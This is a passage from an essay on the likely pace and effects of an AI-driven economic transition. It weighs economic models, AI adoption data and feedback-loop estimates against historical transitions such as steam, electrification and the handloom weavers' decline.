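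They also give reasons to expect the physical limits to loosen. Scientists could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the most useful experiment, reanalyse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. A shortage of technicians would attract people from other jobs, and eventually robots would do some of the work. These arguments are good for materials science or protein chemistry, but weaker for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

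They also reply that even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics and computing might advance far enough to produce a century's progress on average. This may be true of an index of discoveries, but a cancer patient would still need better drugs. They acknowledge in a note that a sector whose productivity jumps can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, once employed most American workers and now produces less than 1 per cent of American output.

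### How much can the last tenth of the work hold back?

Economists measure this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an elasticity of 1 when they combine thinking with equipment. At 0.5 the two are strong complements, and output follows a simple formula:

output = 1 ÷ (s/x + 1 − s)

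Here s is the share of initial costs that goes to the tasks AI improves, and x is how many times more of those tasks the economy can do. Similarly, if nine weeks of a ten-week project become instant, the project still takes one week, so a team can finish at most ten times as many projects.

| Share of tasks AI improves | Tenfold improvement | Thousandfold improvement | Unlimited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
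| 50% | 1.8 times the output | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

When AI improves 90 per cent of tasks, going from a thousandfold improvement to an unlimited one adds almost nothing to output, but extending AI to most of the remaining tasks raises output by another factor of ten. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1, output would have no ceiling, which is why much of the disagreement about explosive growth is over the value of this elasticity.

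Charles Jones, who published the research equation, calls the tasks that stay slow "weak links", because a chain can't be stronger than its weakest one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he cites computers as a warning, since they have become vastly cheaper and faster over several decades while growth in the richest countries has stayed at around 2 per cent a year. If software makes up 2 per cent of the economy, the formula above gives a gain of only 2 per cent even if software becomes free and unlimited.

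Weak links limit how far output can rise when AI does only some tasks, but they don't rule out a fast transition. At 3 per cent growth a year, world output takes about 78 years to rise tenfold. If AI took over 90 per cent of tasks within 25 years and output rose tenfold in that time, growth would average nearly 10 per cent a year, which no large part of the world has kept up for that long. Growth would then slow unless AI began to do the remaining tasks. Going from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks over another 25 years would keep growth at about the same rate.

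The remaining tasks would probably be mostly physical, at least at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to take them over in what they call an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more factories and output doubles every few years or even months. If the price of robots fell as the price of solar panels has, by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total production, making 100,000 times as many would cut it by about 97.5 per cent. This is a guess by analogy, and robots may not follow the same trend because they have to do more complex things, such as find their way around a kitchen. A high-tech factory also takes one to three years to build, so the first doublings would be slow.

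Humans could keep doing tasks in which people want a human involved, such as serving on a jury or looking after a child, even if robots were able to do them. These tasks might even take up a larger share of spending as everything else got cheaper. This would hold down measured growth, although most people would still feel they had lived through an enormous change.

### AI as a normal technology

The discussion so far leaves out the time people take to adopt an invention. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption causes most of the delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the changes that users and institutions then have to make. Even if a laboratory improves a method in months, a hospital still has to find out whether the resulting product works on its own patients, who is liable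 when it doesn't, and what the nurses should do differently.

One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer reported high accuracy, but in real hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor think users can discover such failures only by running a system in its real setting, and must go slowly where mistakes can kill. They also distinguish trying AI from depending on it. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

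Newer evidence on adoption is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) notes that coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches doctors in research often needs another three to five years to get through regulation and training. Small and medium-sized firms employ 60 per cent of the world's workers and often lack the money or expertise to install AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

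These figures fit what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but they don't refute those who expect an explosion. In that view, the explosion would follow from AI that can replace researchers and managers, and the executives were describing much weaker systems. A more capable AI might also need less help from its users. It could learn a firm's procedures by reading the firm's files, whereas firms had to reorganise around earlier software. Competition might shorten the delay too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if a few countries let automated industry grow quickly, the advantages would put pressure on the rest to follow.

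Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the dispute in late 2025, when they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, which expects rapid change. Both groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a very strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how likely that is. Calling AI a normal technology is therefore a forecast about what the next decade's systems can do, as well as a claim about how slowly institutions change.

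Ord estimates that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years of experience for a senior post, which falls between the two positions. Much of what a hospital director knows comes from making decisions and seeing how they turned out, and few directors write it down. A six-month delay would hardly matter. With a 20-year delay, AGI that arrived in 2050 would not be ready for senior posts until 2070. By then, the share of people alive today who were still living would have fallen from 78 to about 56 per cent.

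A thousand copies of an AI could work in a thousand hospitals and pool what they learn, which no human director can do. This should cut the time the AI needs to see many different cases. But it wouldn't help if the result of a single decision took ten years to appear.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for the loop in AI companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

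They assume that research effort at AI companies and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so each tripling of effort has come with a tripling of efficiency. Tripling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must in turn triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent, which is the threshold they give.

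The real productivity gain per point appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only about 4 per cent a point.

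They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. The calculation is too sensitive to its assumptions to support much confidence either way. Their 15 per cent threshold depends on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but one of the other estimates they list is ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent from the engineers' survey. The threshold could also be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than they assumed, companies are getting less progress for each unit of it, which raises the threshold.

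Anthropic employees have since reported a twelvefold gain with the company's best internal model. That would make the loop look stronger, because the rise from fourfold to twelvefold is another tripling. If the internal model scores less than about seven points above the model behind the earlier figure, the latest gains are past the threshold. But self-ratings are a poor guide, and the computing power needed for experiments may be what limits research. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Economists have tried to estimate whether extra labour can replace that computing power, but they have no firm answer.

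METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed also doesn't show whether a self-sustaining loop has begun, because a company can speed up without one by buying more chips and hiring more people. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how many chips and people Anthropic added, and companies rarely publish this.

Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of its own software than others. Suppose training requires two processes that take equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, the total would only halve. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as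 fast.

Forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that changes in those assumptions moved the AI Futures Project's dates more than new evidence about AI did.

### Would faster AI research change everything else?

The pilot survey that produced the 20 and 8 per cent forecasts of a threefold speed-up before 2029 is also relevant here. METR (2025) ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute and surveyed only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

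METR also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if AI did better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' median hardly moved, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. Perhaps the experts already expected such systems, or perhaps they thought computing power would still hold research back, but with eight people the result could easily be due to chance.

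The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The survey included events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. For each of the four extreme events, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when METR told them to assume that AI progress had become ten times as fast. The experts generally took faster progress to mean AGI, which they expected to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters saw physical barriers and expected people to intervene. This is the same disagreement about weak links, and better measurements of AI research won't resolve it.

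People who work on AI divide along similar lines. In Field and colleagues' interviews, the academics were more doubtful than the company staff. The staff have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to give their opinion extra weight, but they also have more to gain if they are right. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that the Georgetown research centre held in July 2025, describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research and others who see AI as one more software tool.

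The effect on the economy also depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might accelerate first in narrow skills that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, which are the skills the loop needs. The rest of the economy may depend on broader abilities that are harder to test and on data that nobody has collected. In that case, AI research could accelerate sharply while economic growth hardly changed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests in 2026 showed a split of this kind. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but failed most of the time at complex debugging.

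*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, looked for the same unevenness in ordinary office work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing at a small group of tasks to mastering them, giving the people who do them little warning. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at nearly everything. The study found mostly a rising tide, with models improving on short and long tasks together.

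This is some evidence against a purely narrow acceleration, at least for text-based work up to autumn 2025. It also suggests that many workers would see the change coming. But broad progress can still be fast, as the study's projections for 2030 suggest. How long the economy would take to change would depend on employers, regulators and construction, which the study didn't cover.

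## How long did earlier technological transitions take?

In earlier transitions, people kept using old machinery for decades after something better appeared. Steam made a clear difference to British productivity only about 80 years after James Watt's steam patent. Electric motors took about 35 years to do the same in American factories. Someone who started work at 15 in the year of the first factory motor would have been 51 when electricity overtook steam.

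Farming took far longer than either. Archaeologists date the first farming villages in the Near East to roughly 9000 BC, and farming reached Britain around 4000 BC. If the farming economy doubled every 900 years, as Robin Hanson estimated, it grew by about 5.5 per cent in seventy years, too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

The later cases have better records. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) calculates how much steam added to British growth in each period. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the economy and that prompts further inventions. For electricity, *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American factories adopted electric motors, and *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) examines the jump in productivity that came with electrification.

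| Transition | First practical use | Wide use | Clear effect on productivity | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | about 9000 BC, Near East | about 4000 BC in Britain | too slow to date | usual archaeological dates |
| British industrialisation | 1760–80 | early 1850s, with the main railway lines open | 1831–73 | Crafts |
| Steam in Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1830, level with water power | 1850–70 | Crafts |
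| Electric motors in American factories | 1883 | 1919, just over half of the power driving machines | 1919–29 | Devine for use, David and Wright for productivity |
| Computing in the United States | 1951, first commercial computers | 1980s, with as large a share of income as steam had in 1850–70 | 1996–2001 | usual date for 1951, Crafts for the rest |

"Wide use" means something different in each row because the records measure different things, so the gaps between the columns are accurate to within a decade or so at best.

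### Why did steam take so long?

Crafts added up two effects of steam on output per worker, the increase in engine power per worker and the fall in the cost of each unit of power. Between 1760 and 1830, the two together added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Over the thirty years from 1800, that would have made output per worker about 0.6 per cent higher. The contribution rose to 0.20 points a year in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70, when about two-thirds of it came from railways.

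*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention, while its earlier draft gives a lag of about eighty. Both figures fit the same estimates, because the peak period began 81 years after the patent and ended 101 years after it.

For most of that time, steam engines weren't good enough for wide use. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire cotton mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and many mills could get power from a river for less. Water power kept growing alongside steam, more than tripling in Britain between 1760 and 1870. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines burned much less but needed better boilers, and they became worth buying for textile mills only from the 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8. Even then, mining and cotton used almost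 half of all steam power, and farms and most services used hardly any.

These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the savings firms made by clustering in large cities once they no longer needed a river for power. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and may have been considerable afterwards, so including them would put steam's effect even later.

Steam's slow start also helps explain why efficiency across Britain barely improved during early industrialisation, even as new mills went up all over Manchester. Output grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, but only 0.3 percentage points of that came from greater efficiency. The rest came from more workers and more capital.

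### From one shaft to many motors

Electricity's delay had a different cause. The motors worked well quite early, but factories had to change around them.

Until the late nineteenth century, a typical factory had one water wheel or steam engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work required a different order. All the shafts turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

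The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, switched to electricity in the simplest way possible, by replacing its engines with electric motors. By 1895 it had a hydroelectric plant upriver and motors in the basement next to the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts and belts. The new power source was convenient for the owners, but the weaving floor worked as before.

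A mill in Columbia, South Carolina, had already gone a step further. In 1893, Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both offered it large motors to turn its line shafts. S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, offered seventeen smaller motors, each mounted on the ceiling and driving its own group of machines. The mill accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive. Engineers called this arrangement "group drive". It let managers stop one department while the others kept running, and put machines for related jobs in the same room. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up at most about 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of the total.

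The last step was to remove the shafts and give each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved steadily from one to the next. Removing the overhead belts also made room for travelling cranes and skylights. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

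Crocker and his colleagues were enthusiasts, and Devine thinks they were well ahead of ordinary practice. Still, anyone who attended their meetings could have known by 1901 what separate motors made possible. Most manufacturers took another twenty years to install them, for several reasons:

- Motors for separate machines needed five to seven times the total capacity of a single motor driving the same group, because each had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load.
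- Toolmakers still designed machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models.
- Cheap electricity from power companies came late. In 1909 factories still generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves. Prices fell substantially only from about 1914, as regional power companies grew.
- Owners didn't want to scrap a factory that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine turned its old line shafts with an electric motor until 1962.

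Steam engines were still spreading during this time. Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that the capacity of steam engines driving machines directly rose by half between 1899 and 1909. An observer in 1909 who looked only at sales of steam engines might have concluded that electricity was no threat.

According to David and Wright, American manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. The improvement reached 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their buildings and machines.

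David and Wright also attribute the surge to changes in the labour market and high investment. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived each year, but the war and later legislation ended this. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. High investment in the 1920s also let companies build new factories designed around motors from the start. The 35-year delay therefore depended partly on the war and immigration law, and with a different political history the surge might have come in another decade or been much weaker.

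### Were computers late?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle that became known as the productivity paradox. Paul David, the co-author of the work on electrification, answered it in 1990 with the history of the electric motor. The newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats two of his figures. By about 1900, some twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines. An economist looking for electricity's effect on productivity in 1900 would also have found little. On this view, computers needed more time, and offices needed to be reorganised as factories had been.

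In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts disputes that computers were slow to raise productivity. He argues that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from them sooner. He estimates that computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, while steam added at most 0.38 points a year in its best period. The 0.68 points were half the growth in American output per hour between 1974 and 1990. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality in a way that favors computers in this comparison, but Crafts estimates the effect at a little under 0.2 points, which would still leave computers ahead.

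Growth accounting can show a large contribution from computers even when total growth is disappointing, because it counts what firms got from computers without estimating what they would have done otherwise. A company that bought computers might otherwise have bought better lorries. The contribution from all other kinds of capital fell from 0.36 percentage points a year in 1974–90 to 0.06 in 1991–95, which is consistent with firms buying computers instead of other equipment, though other things could have caused the fall. Total growth rose clearly only in 1996–2001, from about 1.5 to 2.4 per cent a year.

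David's account and Crafts's can both be right, since computers were useful early and firms got more out of them later. Computing contributed more to growth in the 1980s than steam ever had, yet Solow still couldn't see it in the productivity statistics. AI could likewise contribute for a decade or more without showing up in those statistics, which would make it hard to tell whether a transition has started.

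### How quickly does a technology arrive?

The cases so far come from the countries that first used each technology on a large scale. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked at how long other countries took. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, they estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The gap shrank over time, from more than a century for steamships and motor ships to less than twenty years for personal computers.

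This is the best evidence that transitions are speeding up, but it covers only when a technology first arrives in a country. A country can count as having adopted the telephone when only a few ministries have one. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they first adopt a technology but falling further behind in how much they use it.

Two-fifths of American adults had tried generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas electric lighting took two decades to reach 3 per cent of homes. But AI's share of working hours was smaller than electric motors' share of factory power in 1900. Although these shares measure different things, in both cases many people had seen the technology and few firms depended on it.

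Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect of AI at their firms. Many of these firms are probably at the same stage as the Ponemah mill. Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff a chatbot that drafts letters. Each letter takes less time, but the claim still waits in the same queues for the same approvals. To get more out of AI, the insurer might let it settle simple claims by itself and move the staff to disputed ones. Besides opening accounts for employees, it would then have to decide who is responsible for wrong decisions, put its records into a form the AI can use, and train people for different jobs.

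The companies that make AI are further ahead, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that they now use it for much of their own coding and research. General Electric was in a similar position in 1892, when its plant at Schenectady, New York, which had 43 motors, was probably the first large factory to use group drive. Its salesmen had a working example to show customers, but another 27 years passed before electricity supplied half the power for American factory machines. Other firms may eventually use AI as Anthropic does now, but its example may not help predict when.

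### Can these delays date the AI transition?

One way to apply this history to AI is to add an earlier technology's delay to AI's start date, but AI has several plausible start dates. Researchers founded the field in 1956, the image-recognition program AlexNet drew attention to modern neural networks in 2012, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. For each date, the table adds the delay between first practical use and a clear effect on productivity.

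| Delay taken from | Counting from 1956 | From 2012 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (81 years) | 2037 | 2093 | 2103 |
| Electric motors (36 years) | 1992 | 2048 | 2058 |
| Computing (45 years) | 2001 | 2057 | 2067 |

Two of these dates have already passed without a visible effect from AI. The others run from 2037 to 2103. About nine in ten people alive today will still be alive in 2037, and fewer than one in five in 2103, so the method doesn't show whether most of them will see the transition.

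The delays themselves are just as uncertain, because they depend on the start date chosen. Steam's delay is 138 years if counted from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines. Computing's delay falls to less than twenty years if counted from the first personal computers in the late 1970s, as Makrehchi does in his history of recent technology. A writer can therefore make the AI transition look slow by dating steam from Newcomen and AI from ChatGPT, or fast by dating computing from the personal computer and AI from AlexNet.

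Three cases would be too few to establish a pattern even if everyone agreed on the dates. Economists have proposed many more general-purpose technologies, including lasers and the factory system, but David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions. The three cases also aren't independent, since electric motors replaced steam engines and computers run on electricity.

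Historians study steam and electricity because they eventually changed the economy. Technologies that never did get less attention. If AI has little effect on productivity in its early years, the history of electricity makes that unsurprising, but it doesn't make a later surge likely, because technologies that never matter much also have little effect early on.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Power companies had to build generating stations and run wires to every factory. AI companies need data centres, but they can deliver a new model overnight over the internet to computers people already own. Makrehchi thinks adoption has sped up with each wave of computing, from the personal computer to the internet, mobile phones and AI. Businesses also replace software more often than buildings, so fewer of them should delay adopting AI because their old systems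 still work, as factories with working line shafts did with electricity.

AI might also help firms adopt AI, whereas steam engines and electric motors could not help with their own adoption. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free, because factories gained little from motors unless somebody planned the change. A capable AI could do much of that planning for thousands of firms at once.

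This could shorten delays caused by a shortage of skill. It would do less about owners who keep old equipment because it is still profitable, or regulators who want to see three years of results. Steam's history also suggests that a technology may need decades of improvement before it beats a cheap alternative, a delay that doesn't depend on customers. AI is improving much faster than steam engines did, so this delay should be shorter. If all the delays shrank to a third of electricity's, AI would have a clear effect on productivity about twelve years after its first practical use, or around 2034 counting from ChatGPT's release. No earlier general-purpose technology has affected productivity that quickly, unless one counts computing from the late 1970s and accepts Crafts's view that it was useful almost at once.

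### Have technologies ever jumped ahead?

Averages over a whole economy can hide sudden advances in particular technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, looked for past examples of such advances. The team measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each invention was. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That would be 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump would be 95 years. The team called a jump of at least 100 years large, and called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

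Grace (2020) reports that a study of 38 trends found ten events that had caused large, robust jumps and another five that had caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

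Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Many of the about ninety suggestions they began with came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and people tend to suggest famous inventions. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate review of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. Its author supposes, for the sake of argument, that only a third of those would pass the stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8 per cent.

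Large jumps were also more common in some kinds of measure than others. Robust or not, they appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram, but the team found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper. Penicillin cured syphilis, but the fall in American deaths from the disease did not get more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. A sudden advance in one AI ability would therefore fit the record well, while a sudden change in what most people can buy or how long they live would be much more unusual.

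An invention can also permanently change the rate of progress. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled about every 43 years, compared with every 104 years before. A reader in 1500 would have noticed more books, but the full effect took generations to build up.

The study includes two trends from AI. The best chess programs improved between 1984 and 2018 without any jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet's success at recognising images wasn't such a jump either, but the evidence for this is weak because the study had only two years of earlier competition results for working out the previous rate.

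## What happened to people who lived through earlier transitions?

The average British worker's real wages rose by only about 5 per cent between 1790 and 1830, even as cotton mills spread across Lancashire. Between 1820 and 1860 they rose by nearly 40 per cent. An average worker who started in 1790 and worked for forty years therefore saw much less wage growth than one who started in 1820.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives average real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) at ten-year intervals. The table shows these averages over four working lives, from age 20 to age 60.

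| Working life | Change in average real wages |
|---|---|
| 1770–1810 | +10% |
| 1790–1830 | +5% |
| 1810–1850 | +36% |
| 1820–1860 | +39% |

People who started work in 1860 did better still. Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year from 1860 to 1900, or 89 per cent over the forty years. Most of the gains went to the children and grandchildren of the first factory workers.

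### Why did wages lag behind output?

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published an account of English workers who stayed poor while their employers grew rich. The economic historian Robert Allen uses the term "Engels' pause" for the decades in which British output per worker rose much faster than real wages. He estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. The worst stretch was 1800 to 1830, when real wages didn't grow at all. Wages then grew faster than output, rising by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

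Much of the difference went to business owners. Profits made up about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century and more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20.

Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital. The new machinery needed mills, and the people who worked in them needed houses and streets. Employers couldn't easily substitute workers for equipment, so capital became very profitable. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, so did investment, from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

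He tested the explanation by running a model of the economy with parts of the history removed. Without faster technical progress, output per worker didn't grow and inequality didn't rise. Without population growth, wages almost kept up with output, because the country had fewer new workers to equip and house. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose quickly, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

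Allen concludes that wages couldn't have risen with productivity because the country needed the savings that came from profits, but his model can't establish that. The government borrowed heavily until 1815 to fight France, using savings that could have financed mills and houses. Peace might have shortened the pause in wage growth. Allen treats the wars as incidental because his model reproduces the pattern without them, but fitting one country's history doesn't rule out another cause that operated at the same time.

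### Did employers really take the gains?

The size of the pause in real wage growth depends on which wage series one uses. Crafts corrects the estimated growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 from 46 to 39 per cent, and published estimates of real wage growth over the same years fall both above and below 39 per cent.

| Source of the wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
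| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's cost of living | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figure is high mainly because he uses a different cost-of-living index. Allen thinks that some of Clark's prices are better than Feinstein's and others are worse, and he still finds a pause in Clark's series, though a weaker one. Most historians start from daily wages and then have to guess how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf avoid this in *Unreal wages* (2019) by using payments to workers hired by the year, and they find that the usual method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. But workers on yearly contracts had more security than most. And if incomes rose partly because people worked more days, they gave up free time for some of the gain.

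Crafts keeps Allen's wage series and raises a separate objection about prices. A cotton worker made cloth, which was getting much cheaper, but spent most of her pay on food and rent, which weren't. Between 1770 and 1840 the average wage rose by 27 per cent when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but by 40 per cent when adjusted for the prices of what the economy produced. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, close to the second figure, so on these figures labour's share of national income fell only slightly, from 61 per cent in 1770 to 59 per cent in 1840. The share going to profits rose from 17 to 28 per cent, mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 12.5 per cent.

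If this is right, early industrialisation is a poor precedent for the fear that AI will move income from workers to owners. Crafts says so himself, and his price data are better than those Allen had in 2009. But families' living standards depended on what their wages could buy, and he agrees that this rose very slowly, by less than 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. He considers even that a good result, because in earlier centuries population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut wages by about a quarter.

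### The handloom weavers

National averages also combine people who gained with people who lost. The best-documented losers are the men who wove cotton cloth by hand at home.

Mechanical spinning at first made hand-loom weavers prosperous. In the 1770s and 1780s, spinning mills flooded the market with cheap yarn. Women who had spun at home lost their work, but the yarn still had to be woven by hand because there was no good weaving machine. Weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Before the boom, they had earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017). Between 1793 and 1817, they earned on average about a third more than a labourer.

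Handloom weavers' high pay also gave manufacturers a reason to replace them. Around 1800, a piece of standard cloth sold for about 300 pence. Allen calculates that at that price a power loom covered its costs if its shuttle crossed the cloth 33 times a minute, half the speed of a good handloom weaver. If weavers had still been earning 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the cloth would have cost 245 pence and the machine would have needed about 70 crossings a minute. Engineers didn't reach that speed until around 1820, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for the extra development. Linen weavers in Ulster kept their handlooms through the 1840s because their labour was cheap. Mills there installed power looms only after the Famine reduced the workforce and pushed wages up.

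| Year | Handloom weavers in Britain | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

By 1830 pay was back to 75 pence a week, a fall of almost three-quarters from the peak, yet there were still about as many weavers as in 1820. Counting jobs would not have revealed the damage until the late 1830s. Pay began to fall soon after 1815, when power looms made only about 5 per cent of the cloth, which suggests that the machines weren't the only cause. The number of weavers had grown by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, and they were competing with one another for work.

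Handloom weavers who stayed in the trade had few better jobs open to them. Mill owners preferred to hire women and teenagers for the power looms. In Allen's cost model, a power-loom weaver earned 132 pence a week in 1818, less than half of handloom weavers' peak earnings but well above what handloom weavers were earning by 1830. Farm work paid little. Building labourers earned three to four times as much as handloom weavers by the middle of the century, but the building trade couldn't have absorbed 200,000 more men, many of them too old for heavy work.

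The decline was also slow enough for weavers to try to wait it out. A man who was 20 in 1805 was 60 by the time most of the jobs had gone. Trade recovered every few years, which gave weavers some reason to hope. A weaver already owned or rented a loom, and he could lose his claim to poor relief if he moved to another parish. Many families kept the father at the loom and sent the children to the mill. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers, including many Irish immigrants, kept arriving even as pay fell. The trade shrank mainly because young people stopped entering it and old weavers died.

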